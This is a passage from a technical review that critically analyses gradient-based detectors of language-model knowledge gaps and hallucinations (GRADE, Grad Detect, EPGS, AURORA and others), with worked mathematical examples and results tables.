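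| | Eigenvalues | Σ λ / λ₁ (GRADE-pre) | Σ λ² / λ₁² (GRADE-pos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error signals | 8, 1, 0 | 9/8 = 1.125 | 65/64 = 1.016 |
| MLP vectors | 4, 1, 1 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 18/16 = 1.125 |
| Rank ratio | | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The long formula gives the same table of dot products. It applies the pseudo-inverses to the gradient, whose rows are (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The table's intrinsic dimension is 1.125, while the gradient's stable rank is 1.05.

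Multiplying every error signal by ten turns the eigenvalues into 800, 100 and 0. Both ratios stay the same, even though every weight would change ten times as fast.

Changing only some of the error signals can move the ratio in the opposite direction to the error. Suppose the error signals of the first two tokens double to (4, 0). The eigenvalues become 32 and 1, and the GRADE-pre ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.69. If those two error signals shrink to (0.7, 0) instead, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.98, and the ratio rises to 1.32. Ipsen and Saibaba show more generally that adding a matrix with no negative eigenvalues can lower the intrinsic dimension.

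The value of 1.32 also conflicts with the description of the ratio as a proportion. With the ordinary rank, the ratio could not exceed 1, because the gradient lies within the space of the MLP vectors. With the stable rank it can, because one dominant MLP vector can make the denominator small while the error signals point in several directions. For *n* tokens, the ratio can in principle range from 1/*n* to *n*. It compares how evenly two sets of vectors spread over their directions, not what share of one set lies within the other.

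### An update towards which answer?

Calling the gradient a required knowledge update suggests that the update would supply the missing knowledge. Whether it would do so depends on the target. Suppose the model continues the Beats Music query with "Sony" at a probability of 0.9 and "Apple" at 0.05. As Katz and colleagues set out, the derivative of the loss with respect to each token's output score is *p* − 1 for the target and *p* for every other token:

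| Target | Derivative for "Sony" | Derivative for "Apple" |
|---|---|---|
| "Apple" (the true answer) | +0.90 | −0.95 |
| "Sony" (the model's answer) | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its derivative. Training on the true answer would make "Apple" more likely and "Sony" less likely, while training on the pseudo-label would make "Sony" even more likely. GRADE-pos uses the pseudo-label, so a training step with its gradient would make the model more certain of what it said, whether or not this was right.

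GRADE-pre has the same property. Lowering the entropy raises the scores of tokens whose probability is above e^−*H*, where *H* is the entropy, and lowers the scores of the others. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this threshold is 0.72, so the training step would raise the score of whichever token had probability 0.9, whether that was "Apple" or "Sony".

Katz and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "Pikachu is a type of" and computed the gradient for the target "music". They then converted the error signals into the vocabulary tokens they most resembled. At the last token of the prompt, the signals in most layers pointed towards "music", and in the top layers they also pointed away from "Pokémon". The gradient described how to change the model to give this false answer, just as it would have for a true one.

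Wang and colleagues correctly write that gradients estimate the required updates "for a given target". But the argument for using them to detect missing knowledge holds only if the target is the correct answer. When the target is the model's own answer, a large or complicated update shows at most that the model is far from certain about that answer.

### What the number of directions reflects

The stable rank also doesn't count missing facts. If the loss depends on a single output token, as in GRADE-pre, every error signal in the model comes from one vector δ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output scores. By the chain rule, the error signal for token *t* in a given layer is

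Δₜ = δ*J*ₜ

where the matrix *J*ₜ describes how a small change to that token's MLP output would affect the scores. Since δ is the same for all tokens, their error signals can point in different directions only because the matrices *J*ₜ differ. These depend on how attention and the later layers pass information from each token to the output. One missing fact can therefore produce many directions, and a question that requires three missing facts can produce few.

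This could still help to detect knowledge gaps. Geva and colleagues found that when a model recalls a fact, early MLP blocks add information at the subject's last token and later attention layers extract it. A model that instead guesses a common company name might use the token "Music" less, which would change the matrix *J*ₜ for that token and possibly the number of directions. This might explain why GRADE could work, but the formula alone doesn't imply that guessing gives a higher ratio than recall.

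A few tokens probably determine most of the count. In GPT-2 XL, Katz and colleagues found the largest error signals at the subject's tokens in the first layers, and at the last token about a quarter to halfway through the model. Most other tokens had error signals close to zero, which still add to the ordinary rank but hardly affect the stable rank.

Gradient rank may also reflect how complex a text is. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradients that different kinds of training data produce. Higher-quality data usually had a higher effective rank, a related count of directions, and reasoning data had a much higher one than ordinary instruction data. Li and colleagues take this to mean that more complex tasks produce richer gradients. They also found similar patterns in models of the same family regardless of size. Larger models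 usually know more, so a measure that mainly reflected missing knowledge would probably change with size.

However, these comparisons are between whole types of data and use the training answers as targets, so they don't show what makes the ratio differ between two trivia questions of the same form. They still make it important to test GRADE on right and wrong answers of similar complexity, especially in mathematics, where harder problems lead to both longer reasoning and more errors.

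In Wang and colleagues' plots, the average ratios for answerable and unanswerable questions are close together in every layer, and the differences vary inconsistently from one layer to the next. This is also evidence against reading a high ratio as a sign that much of the activated knowledge needs updating, because unanswerable questions should then have clearly higher ratios, at least in the layers that matter most for recall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the classifier needs the pattern across all layers. This is a reasonable way to build a detector, but a network with 52,000 weights has to learn the pattern from examples, so the pattern has no obvious meaning as an amount of missing knowledge.

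### Ignoring the size of the gradient

Ignoring the gradient's size is useful when a model is confidently wrong. If the model gives its own answer a probability of 0.9, the derivative for that token is −0.1, and at 0.99 it is −0.01. A detector that used only the size of this gradient would treat the second answer as better known, even if it was false. The rank ratio avoids this problem because it stays the same when all the error signals shrink in proportion. Two answers with the same probability, one recalled and one mistaken, could still have different ratios if the model arrived at them in different ways.

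But the same property makes the ratio a poor measure of how much a model needs to change. A model that is almost certain of a correct answer needs hardly any update, so such a measure should approach zero as the model becomes more certain. The ratio can instead stay the same while the gradient shrinks towards zero. Ipsen and Saibaba set the stable rank of a zero matrix to 0, but every other matrix has a stable rank of at least 1, however small its entries.

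Unlike the stable rank, the ordinary rank with a fixed cut-off depends partly on the size of the error signals. If all error signals grow tenfold, the eigenvalues of C_g grow a hundredfold, and some of them may rise above the 10⁻⁶ cut-off that Wang and colleagues use for the ordinary rank. Their switch to the stable rank reduced numerical noise, but it also removed the part of the measurement that depended on how large an update the model would need.

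### The last layer of GRADE-pre

GRADE-pre can't measure anything about the gradient in the last MLP block. Its loss depends only on the output at the question's last token. Information from earlier tokens reaches that output through attention, but no attention layer follows the last MLP block. Changing that block's output at any earlier token therefore has no effect on the loss, so the error signals for those tokens are all zero.

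Only one row of Δ is left, so ΔΔᵀ has a single non-zero eigenvalue and the numerator is exactly 1. Katz and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any loss on the last token alone, and their measurements confirmed that the gradients in the last MLP block have a rank of 1. The ratio for this layer is then

rank ratio = 1 / stable rank of the MLP vectors

In the three-token example, this ratio would be 1/1.5 = 0.67 whatever the last token's error signal was. It depends only on the MLP vectors, whose rank is the kind of quantity that correlated most strongly with input length in Wang and colleagues' test. The division can't cancel the effect of length here, because a longer input can raise the denominator but not the numerator.

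This follows from the paper's formula, which defines the entropy for a single next-token distribution. It would not apply to an implementation that summed the entropy over every token of the question. It also affects only one of the 32 ratios for Llama 3.1 8B, so the classifier could do well without that ratio. Still, at least one of the method's inputs is purely a measurement of the forward pass, although Wang and colleagues present gradients as the alternative to such measurements.

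GRADE-pos has a milder version of the same limit. In the last layer, only the positions that predict an answer token have error signals, so the numerator can't exceed the number of answer tokens included in the loss. With one token, the numerator is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. With four, it can range from 1 to 4. Answer length, a surface feature, therefore limits the ratio in this layer.

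### Does the interpretation matter?

A defender of GRADE can reply that a trained classifier only needs inputs that differ between questions the model can answer and questions it can't, even if those inputs have no clear meaning. Even a gradient towards the wrong answer may contain useful information about how the model produced that answer. On this view, the method works if the rank ratios predict errors on new questions, whatever the ratios are called.

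The revised paper moves partly in this direction by adding the term "update pressure" to the "required knowledge updates" of the first version, from April 2026. The new term is more accurate because it doesn't imply that the update would correct the answer. But the abstract still uses the older phrase, and "pressure" suggests a force that can be strong or weak, whereas the rank ratio is the same for a large gradient and a tiny one of the same shape. "Diversity of error signals relative to MLP vectors" would describe the ratio better, though it makes the link to knowledge less obvious.

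The reply is a sound defence of the detector, but it applies equally to hidden-state probes, which Wang and colleagues criticise because they can predict errors from features that are not knowledge. If GRADE can use a correlate, so can a hidden-state probe, as long as the correlate holds up on new questions. The case for gradients then has to depend on how stable their predictions are when the wording, the prompt or the source of the questions changes, not on what a gradient supposedly represents.

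Researchers could also test whether the signal comes from the gradients by training the same classifier three times, once each on the numerators, the denominators and the ratios from all layers. If the denominators alone did about as well as the ratios, GRADE would in effect be another hidden-state method, and the backward pass would be unnecessary. If the classifier's accuracy came mostly from the numerators, the error signals would contain information that the MLP vectors' stable rank misses. Adding the length of the question and answer as a fourth set of inputs would show how much of either result comes from length.

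## Other gradient signals: size, direction and sensitivity to noise

GRADE's rank ratio counts directions in the gradient but ignores the gradient's size and where it points. Other detectors use one or both of these. They measure the gradient's size, compare its direction with that of gradients from labelled questions, add noise to the input to see how the gradient changes, or calculate how far a training step would turn the existing weights.

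In *Embedding and Gradient Say Wrong*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present EGH, an early detector that combines a gradient with hidden states. They assume that a made-up answer depends less on the question than a correct one does. EGH runs the model on the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. One feature is the difference between the final hidden states of the two runs, and the other is the gradient of the divergence between their token probabilities. A small network classifies a weighted sum of the two features.

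With Llama 2 7B, EGH was 97.2 percent accurate on the question-answering part of HaluEval, a collection of right and wrong answers that ChatGPT wrote. SAPLMA, which uses only hidden states, reached 95.3 percent. Since another model wrote the answers, the test doesn't measure whether EGH detects what Llama doesn't know. On HaluEval's dialogues, adding the gradient to the hidden-state feature raised accuracy only from 76.5 to 77.4 percent. The gradient alone reached 74.2 percent.

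The mathematical argument for the gradient feature has a gap. Hu and colleagues derive the feature from a Taylor series around the input without the question. At that point the two runs are identical, so the divergence between them is zero. Since zero is its minimum, its gradient is also zero. The gradient that EGH uses must come from another point, which the derivation doesn't cover. The starting assumption also fits factual errors poorly, because a model that names Sony as the owner of Beats Music may depend on the question just as much as one that names Apple. Hu and colleagues accept that EGH is weak at detecting answers that contradict known facts.

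### The size of the gradient

Grünefeld and colleagues use the gradient's size to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from having seen too little data. Limited training data leaves many settings of the weights plausible. If the probability of an answer differs a lot between these settings, the data did not settle the matter. The derivation has three steps:

1. Define the uncertainty as the variance of the answer's probability *p* over all plausible weights θ.
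2. Approximate *p* by a straight line around the model's actual weights θ\*, so that *p*(θ) ≈ *p*(θ\*) + *g* · (θ − θ\*), where *g* is the gradient of the probability. The variance is then *g*ᵀ*Cg*, where the matrix *C* describes how the plausible weights vary together.
3. Assume that all weights are equally uncertain and vary independently, with variance σ². The result is σ²‖*g*‖², where ‖*g*‖ is the length of the gradient.

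σ² is the same for every question, so ranking the questions requires only ‖*g*‖². For a model with two weights, a gradient of (0.3, 0.1) and a σ² of 0.01, the variance is 0.001, so the answer's probability typically varies by about 0.03. If an answer has several tokens, Grünefeld and colleagues use the tokens' average probability.

The third step makes the strongest assumption, because some weights matter to far more of the training data than others. Grünefeld and colleagues defend it by arguing that developers rarely release the training data needed to estimate *C*, and that substitute data can distort the result. They tested this on a small classifier of newsgroup posts. Assuming equal variances gave a rank correlation of 0.979 with the ranking from the full data, while estimating *C* from a single subject area gave 0.920 to 0.962. On problems small enough to sample the plausible weights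 directly, the rank correlation between the squared norm and the sampled variance ranged from 0.44 to 0.99.

The norm was poor at predicting which trivia answers were right. Averaged over four models, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.52, compared with 0.69 for a version of P(True) that also shows the model five alternative answers. On TruthfulQA, both scored 0.55. Combining the norm with *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of the model's output, raised the TruthfulQA score to 0.63, only slightly above the 0.60 for *p*(1 − *p*) alone, which needs no gradient.

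Grünefeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of question. A model can memorise a false trivia answer as firmly as a true one, whereas models with different plausible weights may give different answers to questions about TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions. This explanation fits the average results better than the results for individual models. The norm had an AUROC of 0.60 on TriviaQA and 0.51 on TruthfulQA for Llama 2 7B, but 0.42 and 0.63 for Phi-4.

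Classifiers trained on the norm also failed to transfer between models. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained one on norms from three models and tested it on the fourth, the average AUROC was 0.44 on TriviaQA and 0.48 on TruthfulQA. They point out that σ² is unknown and differs between models, so a norm that is large for one may be small for another.

However, a difference in scale can't explain these scores. A logistic classifier with a single input can only rank questions by increasing or decreasing norm, whatever the scale. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the AUROC fell from 0.60 with its own classifier to 0.40 with one from the other models, which is what a reversed ranking would produce. Phi-4's AUROC on TruthfulQA likewise fell from 0.63 to 0.37. A larger gradient seems to go with wrong answers in some models and right answers in others. This is a serious problem for the idea that the norm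 measures missing knowledge, because the theory predicts the same relationship in every model.

### The direction of the gradient

Grad Detect, by Kamat and colleagues, uses the gradient's direction and ignores its size. It places a fixed reply, either "Sure" or "Unfortunately", after each question instead of the model's own answer, and computes the gradient of the average −log *p* over that reply's tokens. Like GRADE, it takes the gradient of the down-projection in each MLP block.

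Kamat and colleagues then average the gradients of labelled questions separately for those the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. For a new question, they measure how closely its gradient *g* points in the same direction as each class average *r*:

similarity = (*g* · *r*) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*r*‖)

If a question's gradient is (3, 4), its cosine similarity with a class average of (1, 0) is 0.6, and with a class average of (0, 1) it is 0.8. Multiplying the gradient by ten changes neither number. A small transformer takes the similarities from all layers and predicts the class.

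With the fixed reply, every gradient comes from a loss over the same few tokens, so the length and wording of the model's answer can't affect it. But this also means that Grad Detect, like a probe that runs before the answer, evaluates only the question.

On TriviaQA, Grad Detect did better than a probe on the last layer's hidden states for all eleven models. On three other question sets, including TruthfulQA, its AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.86. Its AUROC was higher, 0.97 to 0.99, for predicting whether a model would decline to answer, but that task is easier, particularly since refusals typically begin with "Unfortunately".

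Computing the class averages from only the labelled questions that the model had answered with high confidence lowered accuracy by one to two points, and using only uncertain ones lowered it by six. The choice of reply hardly mattered. Kamat and colleagues tried twelve combinations of reply and class average, and the results differed by less than two points.

Kamat and colleagues' comparison is too weak to support their conclusion that gradients contain information that hidden states don't, because it probes the last layer, which is often a poor layer to probe. Bhatnagar and colleagues' probe, which used a better layer of Qwen2.5-7B, reached 0.87 on TriviaQA from the question alone. Grad Detect scored 0.86 with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The two studies label questions differently, so these scores don't show which method is better, but they leave little evidence that the gradient was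 necessary.

The formula for the gradient gives another reason for doubt. The gradient is a sum over tokens of error signals multiplied by MLP vectors, so the dot product of the gradients for two questions is

*g* · *g*′ = Σₜ Σₛ (Δₜ · Δ′ₛ)(*h*ₜ · *h*′ₛ)

Each term multiplies the similarity of two error signals by the similarity of two MLP vectors. Two questions about the same subject may therefore have similar gradients partly because their MLP vectors are similar. If a model often gets questions about minor footballers wrong, the average gradient for wrong answers will resemble the gradient of any question about a minor footballer. Wang and colleagues' objection to hidden-state probes also applies to Grad Detect. It applies less directly to GRADE, because the MLP vectors normally cancel out of its numerator.

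Kamat and colleagues also say that the last five layers hold over 97 percent of the useful signal. But the first five layers alone keep 96 to 97 percent of the full accuracy, so early and late layers must contain largely the same information. This may be partly because the error signal passes backwards through all the later layers before it reaches an early one.

The percentages also overstate how much signal is retained. With Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 76.2 percent with all layers, 75.1 percent with the last five and 74.0 percent with the first five. Since the test had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, guessing would score 50 percent, which is already 66 percent of the full accuracy. The last five layers keep 96 percent of the improvement over guessing, and the first five keep 92 percent.

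### Sensitivity to noise

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) presents EPGS (Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity), a method for detecting confidently wrong answers. It is based on the hypothesis that many weights support a well-known fact, because the fact appears in many contexts during training. Changing some of those weights slightly should therefore barely affect the loss. An error memorised from a few noisy examples should have less support, so the same change should affect the loss much more. The fact would then lie in a flat minimum of the loss and the error in a sharp one.

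The gradient can reveal the difference even if both answers have almost no loss. Suppose the loss depends on one weight *w* as ½*kw*², where *k* is the curvature. At *w* = 0, both the loss and the gradient are zero whatever *k* is. Moving *w* to 0.1 makes the gradient 0.1 if *k* is 1, but 10 if *k* is 100.

Changing the weights of a large model for every question would be impractical, so Liew and colleagues change the input. The model first answers the question, and a separate program picks out the name or other entity in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan". They compute the gradient of the loss on those tokens for the last layer's weights. They then add random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the question's tokens at the start of the model, and compute the gradient again. The score is

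*S* = ‖*g*‖ × (1 − cos(*g*, *g*ₙ))

where *g* is the gradient without noise, *g*ₙ the gradient with noise, and cos the similarity of their directions. A higher score means that the answer is more likely to be wrong. If *g* is (3, 4) and *g*ₙ is (4, 3), the score is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. If noise turns the gradient to (4, −3), the score is 5. The method needs no labelled questions except to choose a cut-off.

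For example, when asked to name the world's first teletext service, Llama 3 8B answered "Oracle" instead of "Ceefax". The wrong answer scored 87, while the correct answer "troposphere", to a question about the lowest level of the atmosphere, scored 20.

Liew and colleagues tested EPGS on questions for which a model's five randomly sampled answers had much the same meaning. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.78 for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. EPGS beat the best of six other methods by about 12 points on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, but by only 0.5 to 2.7 points on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

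Some of these answers were probably less consistent than the test's purpose requires. A version of semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 on Natural Questions with Llama 3, almost the same as EPGS. If the model's samples had always agreed in meaning, semantic entropy would have been zero for every question and its AUROC would have been 0.5. EPGS may therefore have detected some of this inconsistency.

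The results also depend on how Liew and colleagues decided which answers were right. In the main tests on full question sets, they used BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, and EPGS did best in all 12 combinations of model and question set. When they used word overlap instead, it did best in six. They blame the strictness of word matching, which can reject a correct paraphrase. But BERTScore can accept a wrong answer, such as the name of a different town, because it is similar to the right one. Some reference answers were also poor. The examples of wrong answers include "GED", where the reference answer for a certificate earned after high school is "elementary school education certificate".

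#### Does EPGS measure curvature?

Liew and colleagues calculated the curvature directly for 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, all with a probability above 80 percent. It was on average 2.5 times larger for the wrong answers and had a correlation of 0.855 with the EPGS score. This is the best evidence for their hypothesis, but differences in confidence could explain much of it. For a single token with probability *p*, the loss has a gradient of *p* − 1 and a curvature of *p*(1 − *p*) with respect to that token's output score, so the curvature falls from 0.154 at a probability of 0.81 to 0.010 at 0.99. If the wrong answers had lower probabilities within the permitted range, they would therefore have both larger gradients and larger curvature. Comparing right and wrong answers with the same probability would test the hypothesis better.

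The theory also fits the score poorly. Liew and colleagues give an approximate proof that curvature limits how large the gradient can become under a small amount of noise. The proof assumes that the gradient is zero without noise. But the score is a product that includes the size of that noise-free gradient, so every answer would score zero under this assumption.

At the default setting of 0.1, the noise is 8 to 47 times as large as the embeddings, depending on the model, so very little of the question can remain. If the gradient with noise is almost unrelated to the original one, the cosine is close to zero and the score is roughly ‖*g*‖. EPGS may then work mainly by measuring the size of the gradient, the same kind of signal that did badly in Grünefeld and colleagues' test. Testing ‖*g*‖ alone would be a simple way to find out, but Liew and colleagues don't report that result.

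They argue that the exact amount of noise hardly matters, since results vary by less than 2 percent between settings of 0.001 and 1. Their own figures support this only for TriviaQA:

| Noise setting | Llama 2, TriviaQA | Llama 2, SQuAD | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.775 | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.796 |
| 0.01 | 0.764 | 0.738 | 0.797 | 0.793 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.763 | 0.692 | 0.813 | 0.774 |
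| 1 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.807 | 0.795 |

For Llama 2 on SQuAD, the AUROC ranges from 0.69 to 0.80 depending on the noise level. The default level gives the lowest AUROC for both models on SQuAD, so the main results may understate how well EPGS works there. But the AUROC first falls and then rises as the noise grows, which the theory of flat and sharp minima doesn't predict.

Liew and colleagues acknowledge that EPGS may flag rare facts, because a model may also memorise these from a few examples. They consider this caution desirable when mistakes have serious consequences. That is reasonable if a false alarm only triggers a search. False alarms are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what the model has learned, because a correct answer about an obscure fact would look like an error. Testing EPGS on rare facts that a model answers correctly would show how often this happens.

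### How an update would turn the weights

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *AURORA*, compare the gradient with the weights it would change. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on correct answers and, separately, on wrong ones. The wrong answers turned the weight matrices further from their original directions, especially in the later layers. AURORA looks for the same effect in a single question and answer.

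For a weight matrix *W*, it calculates a hypothetical matrix after one small training step:

*G* = *W* − γ δ*W*

Here δ*W* is the update and γ is the strength of the step. To save computation, the update uses LoRA, which adds two small matrices to each weight matrix and computes gradients only for those.

The first feature describes how unevenly the step turns the matrix. AURORA takes the cosine similarity between each row of *W* and the same row of *G*, then computes the skewness of these values, which is the average cubed distance from their mean, measured in standard deviations. It does the same for the columns. If nine rows have a similarity of 1 and one has 0.9, the skewness is −2.67, so the value is negative when a few rows turn much more than the others. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly say that a strongly positive value indicates this pattern, but the mistake affects only the interpretation,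 because the classifier learns the sign from labelled examples.

The second feature, the rotation ratio, starts by splitting *W* into pairs of input and output directions, each with its own strength. It then describes *G* in terms of the same directions:

*S* = *U*ᵀ*GV*, rotation ratio = size of the off-diagonal part of *S* / size of *S*

The columns of *U* and *V* are the output and input directions. If the step only changes the strengths, *S* is diagonal and the ratio is zero. If *S* has rows (2, 0.2) and (0, 1), the ratio is 0.2/2.24 = 0.09. AURORA uses the 128 strongest pairs of directions.

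The rotation ratio depends heavily on the gradient's size, despite its name. The steps are so small that the ratio's denominator barely changes between questions, while doubling the gradient doubles the numerator. The skewness stays almost the same when the whole gradient grows, because every row then turns further in the same proportion. AURORA therefore combines a measure of the gradient's size with a measure of its pattern.

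The main claim is that AURORA works better than hidden-state methods on question sets it was not trained on. Zhang and colleagues compare it with HARP, which reads a selected part of the hidden states, and report balanced accuracy. Their averages include the training set, which makes both methods look better at transferring than they are. Leaving it out gives the following results, averaged over four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters:

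| Training set | AURORA on the other three sets | HARP on the other three sets |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 81% | 69% |
| HotpotQA, TriviaQA or SQuAD | 80% | 79% |

Most of the advantage thus comes from training on HaluEval. On new questions from the same source as the training set, HARP was slightly better for all four models, averaging 95 to 97 percent against AURORA's 94 to 97 percent. The comparison favours HARP in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues generally used the best possible cut-off for the competing methods but fixed AURORA's at 0.5.

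AURORA transfers well between some question sets and poorly between others. When trained on HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, it was 97 percent accurate on TriviaQA but only 56 percent on HaluEval, which is close to guessing. The accuracy of a detector of missing knowledge should not vary this much. AURORA may be detecting differences in style between right and wrong answers, and these differences may be similar in HotpotQA and TriviaQA but not in HaluEval.

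The classifier is large enough to learn such differences. Zhang and colleagues call it lightweight, but it has 16 layers of 4,096 units, or about 250 million weights, and they train it on 8,000 examples. They also don't compare AURORA with the probability the model gives each answer. A wrong answer from another source may simply be less probable, which would produce a larger gradient and a larger rotation ratio.

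### The conflict over factual recall

On TriviaQA, the gradient norm does little better than guessing, while Grad Detect and EPGS do well. Part of the conflict comes from the tests, as the results for semantic entropy show:

| Gradient method | AUROC on TriviaQA | Semantic entropy in the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (four models) | 0.42–0.60 | 0.51–0.58 |
| Grad Detect (eleven models) | 0.81–0.86 | 0.74–0.81 |
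| EPGS (three main models) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.71–0.77 |

Semantic entropy was also close to chance in Grünefeld and colleagues' test, although it did much better in the other two. For Llama 2 7B, it scored 0.56 in Grünefeld and colleagues' test and 0.71 in Liew and colleagues' test. The gradient methods scored 0.60 and 0.76, so each beat semantic entropy by about 0.05. Most of the gap between the two gradient methods on this model could therefore come from differences in how the researchers generated and graded the answers.

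The grading method alone can have a large effect on measured performance. When Liew and colleagues graded answers by word overlap instead of BERTScore, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.71 to 0.78 for the same model. Grünefeld and colleagues used a language model to grade answers. They also ran compressed versions of all four models, which may have affected both the answers and the gradients.

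However, semantic entropy's score is an imperfect measure of how hard a test is. In additional tests by Liew and colleagues, it scored about 0.60 on TriviaQA with two Qwen2.5 models, while EPGS reached 0.82. A harder test also would not explain why the norm's relationship with correctness seems to reverse between models.

The choice of loss might. Grünefeld and colleagues differentiate the probability *p*, whereas EPGS differentiates −log *p*. The two gradients point along the same line, but the first is *p* times as long as the second. For a single answer token, the derivatives with respect to its own output score have these sizes:

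| Probability of the token | Gradient of *p* | Gradient of −log *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The gradient of −log *p* grows steadily as the model becomes less sure, but the gradient of *p* is largest when *p* is near 0.5 and shrinks again as *p* approaches 0. Errors could therefore have small gradients of *p* in a model whose wrong answers often have very low probabilities, and large ones in a more confident model. The full gradient also depends on how the weights affect the output score, so this is only a possible explanation. Computing both norms for the same answers would test it.

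EPGS does well on TriviaQA even though it produces only one number and has no trained classifier. Training on labelled questions therefore explains less of the difference between Grad Detect and the norm than it might seem to. Grad Detect learns from labels which combinations of layers and classes matter, whereas the norm gives a classifier only one number.

Where researchers take the gradient may matter more. When Liew and colleagues took the gradient with respect to the weights of Llama 2's output matrix instead of its last layer, the AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.76 to 0.58. A norm over all the model's weights could therefore mix useful parts of the gradient with uninformative ones. Restricting the loss to the entity in the answer made little difference on TriviaQA, where answers are short, but on Natural Questions it raised Llama 2's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.70.

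A gradient's direction can contain information that its size lacks. Two answers with the same probability can have equally large gradients that point in different directions, and Grad Detect succeeds even though it discards size. It is less clear what the directions it uses represent, since they could reflect a question's subject or difficulty as well as what the model has learned.

These results don't show whether GRADE's rank ratio detects missing knowledge. The ratio doesn't change with the gradient's overall size, so the norm's failure on TriviaQA is not evidence against it. Grad Detect's success is only weak evidence for it, because two gradients can have the same rank and point in different directions.

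## How the gradient-rank detector performs when the input changes

Wang and colleagues tested how well GRADE predicts errors and whether its predictions stay accurate when the wording, length or source of the questions changes. They ran the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA for factual questions, MMLU for multiple choice, and GSM8K and MATH for mathematics.

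### Labels and training

Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each factual or multiple-choice question and five to each mathematical one. They labelled a question answerable if at least 80 percent of the answers were right and unanswerable if at most 20 percent were. For GSM8K they used limits of 60 and 40 percent. They dropped the questions in between, which left 76.9 to 92.4 percent of the questions.

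With so few samples, some borderline questions are not filtered out. A question that a model answers correctly half the time has an 11 percent chance of landing in one of the two classes with ten samples, and a 38 percent chance with the five samples used for MATH. The labels of such questions are due to chance, which lowers the highest score any detector can reach.

The factual labels also depend on exact matching. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that some papers in this field require an answer to match the reference exactly and others accept one with the same meaning, yet researchers compare the results as though the labels were the same. Exact matching is a particular concern for GRADE-pos because it can make the label depend on the answer's length, and length also affects the GRADE-pos ratio in the last layer.

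Wang and colleagues trained the classifier with a single random seed, which makes the result reproducible but doesn't show how much it would vary across seeds. Kamat and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds. The GRADE tables also have no confidence intervals, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

### Results on the original questions

The table gives AUROC for two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B before the slash and Gemma 2 9B after it. Entropy is the token entropy summed over the whole answer. Wang and colleagues ran Internal Confidence with its weights centred on the last layer and last token, without searching for a better layer.

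| Detector | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.54 / 0.79 | 0.54 / 0.75 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.76 |
| Align-P | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.64 |
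| GRADE-pre | 0.81 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.88 / 0.81 |
| GRADE-pos | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.93 |

Each version of GRADE beats all three other methods in 11 of the 12 combinations. GRADE's average advantage over Align-P is about 0.12, or 0.09 without MMLU. GRADE-pre does best on the two sets of single-fact questions, and GRADE-pos usually does best where the model has to combine facts or reason. GRADE-pre is the fairest comparison with Align-P, which reads only the question, because GRADE-pos also reads the answer.

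For Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues also compared GRADE-pre with three methods that use the model's answers:

| Detector (AUROC) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Embedding | 0.626 | 0.634 | 0.511 | 0.554 | 0.666 | 0.537 |
| SAPLMA | 0.788 | 0.784 | 0.796 | 0.523 | 0.602 | 0.790 |
| Self-consistency | 0.830 | 0.791 | 0.825 | 0.602 | 0.423 | 0.500 |
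| GRADE-pre | 0.888 | 0.895 | 0.810 | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.841 |

GRADE-pre has the highest AUROC on every set except HotpotQA, although it uses less input than the other three methods. SAPLMA is the most informative comparison because it is also a trained detector. Its AUROC is within 0.014 of GRADE-pre's on HotpotQA and within 0.051 on MATH, but at least 0.10 lower on the other sets.

Self-consistency's score of 0.423 on GSM8K is hard to explain, because correct solutions to a problem all reach the same answer, so a measure of agreement should do better than chance. This suggests that Wang and colleagues compared the wording of whole solutions instead of their final answers, which would make self-consistency a much weaker baseline in mathematics than it needs to be.

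#### Accuracy on MMLU

Align-P is more accurate than both versions of GRADE on MMLU for all three models:

| Model | Align-P accuracy | Align-P AUROC | GRADE-pre accuracy | GRADE-pos accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.759 | 0.506 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.755 | 0.476 | 0.735 | 0.734 |
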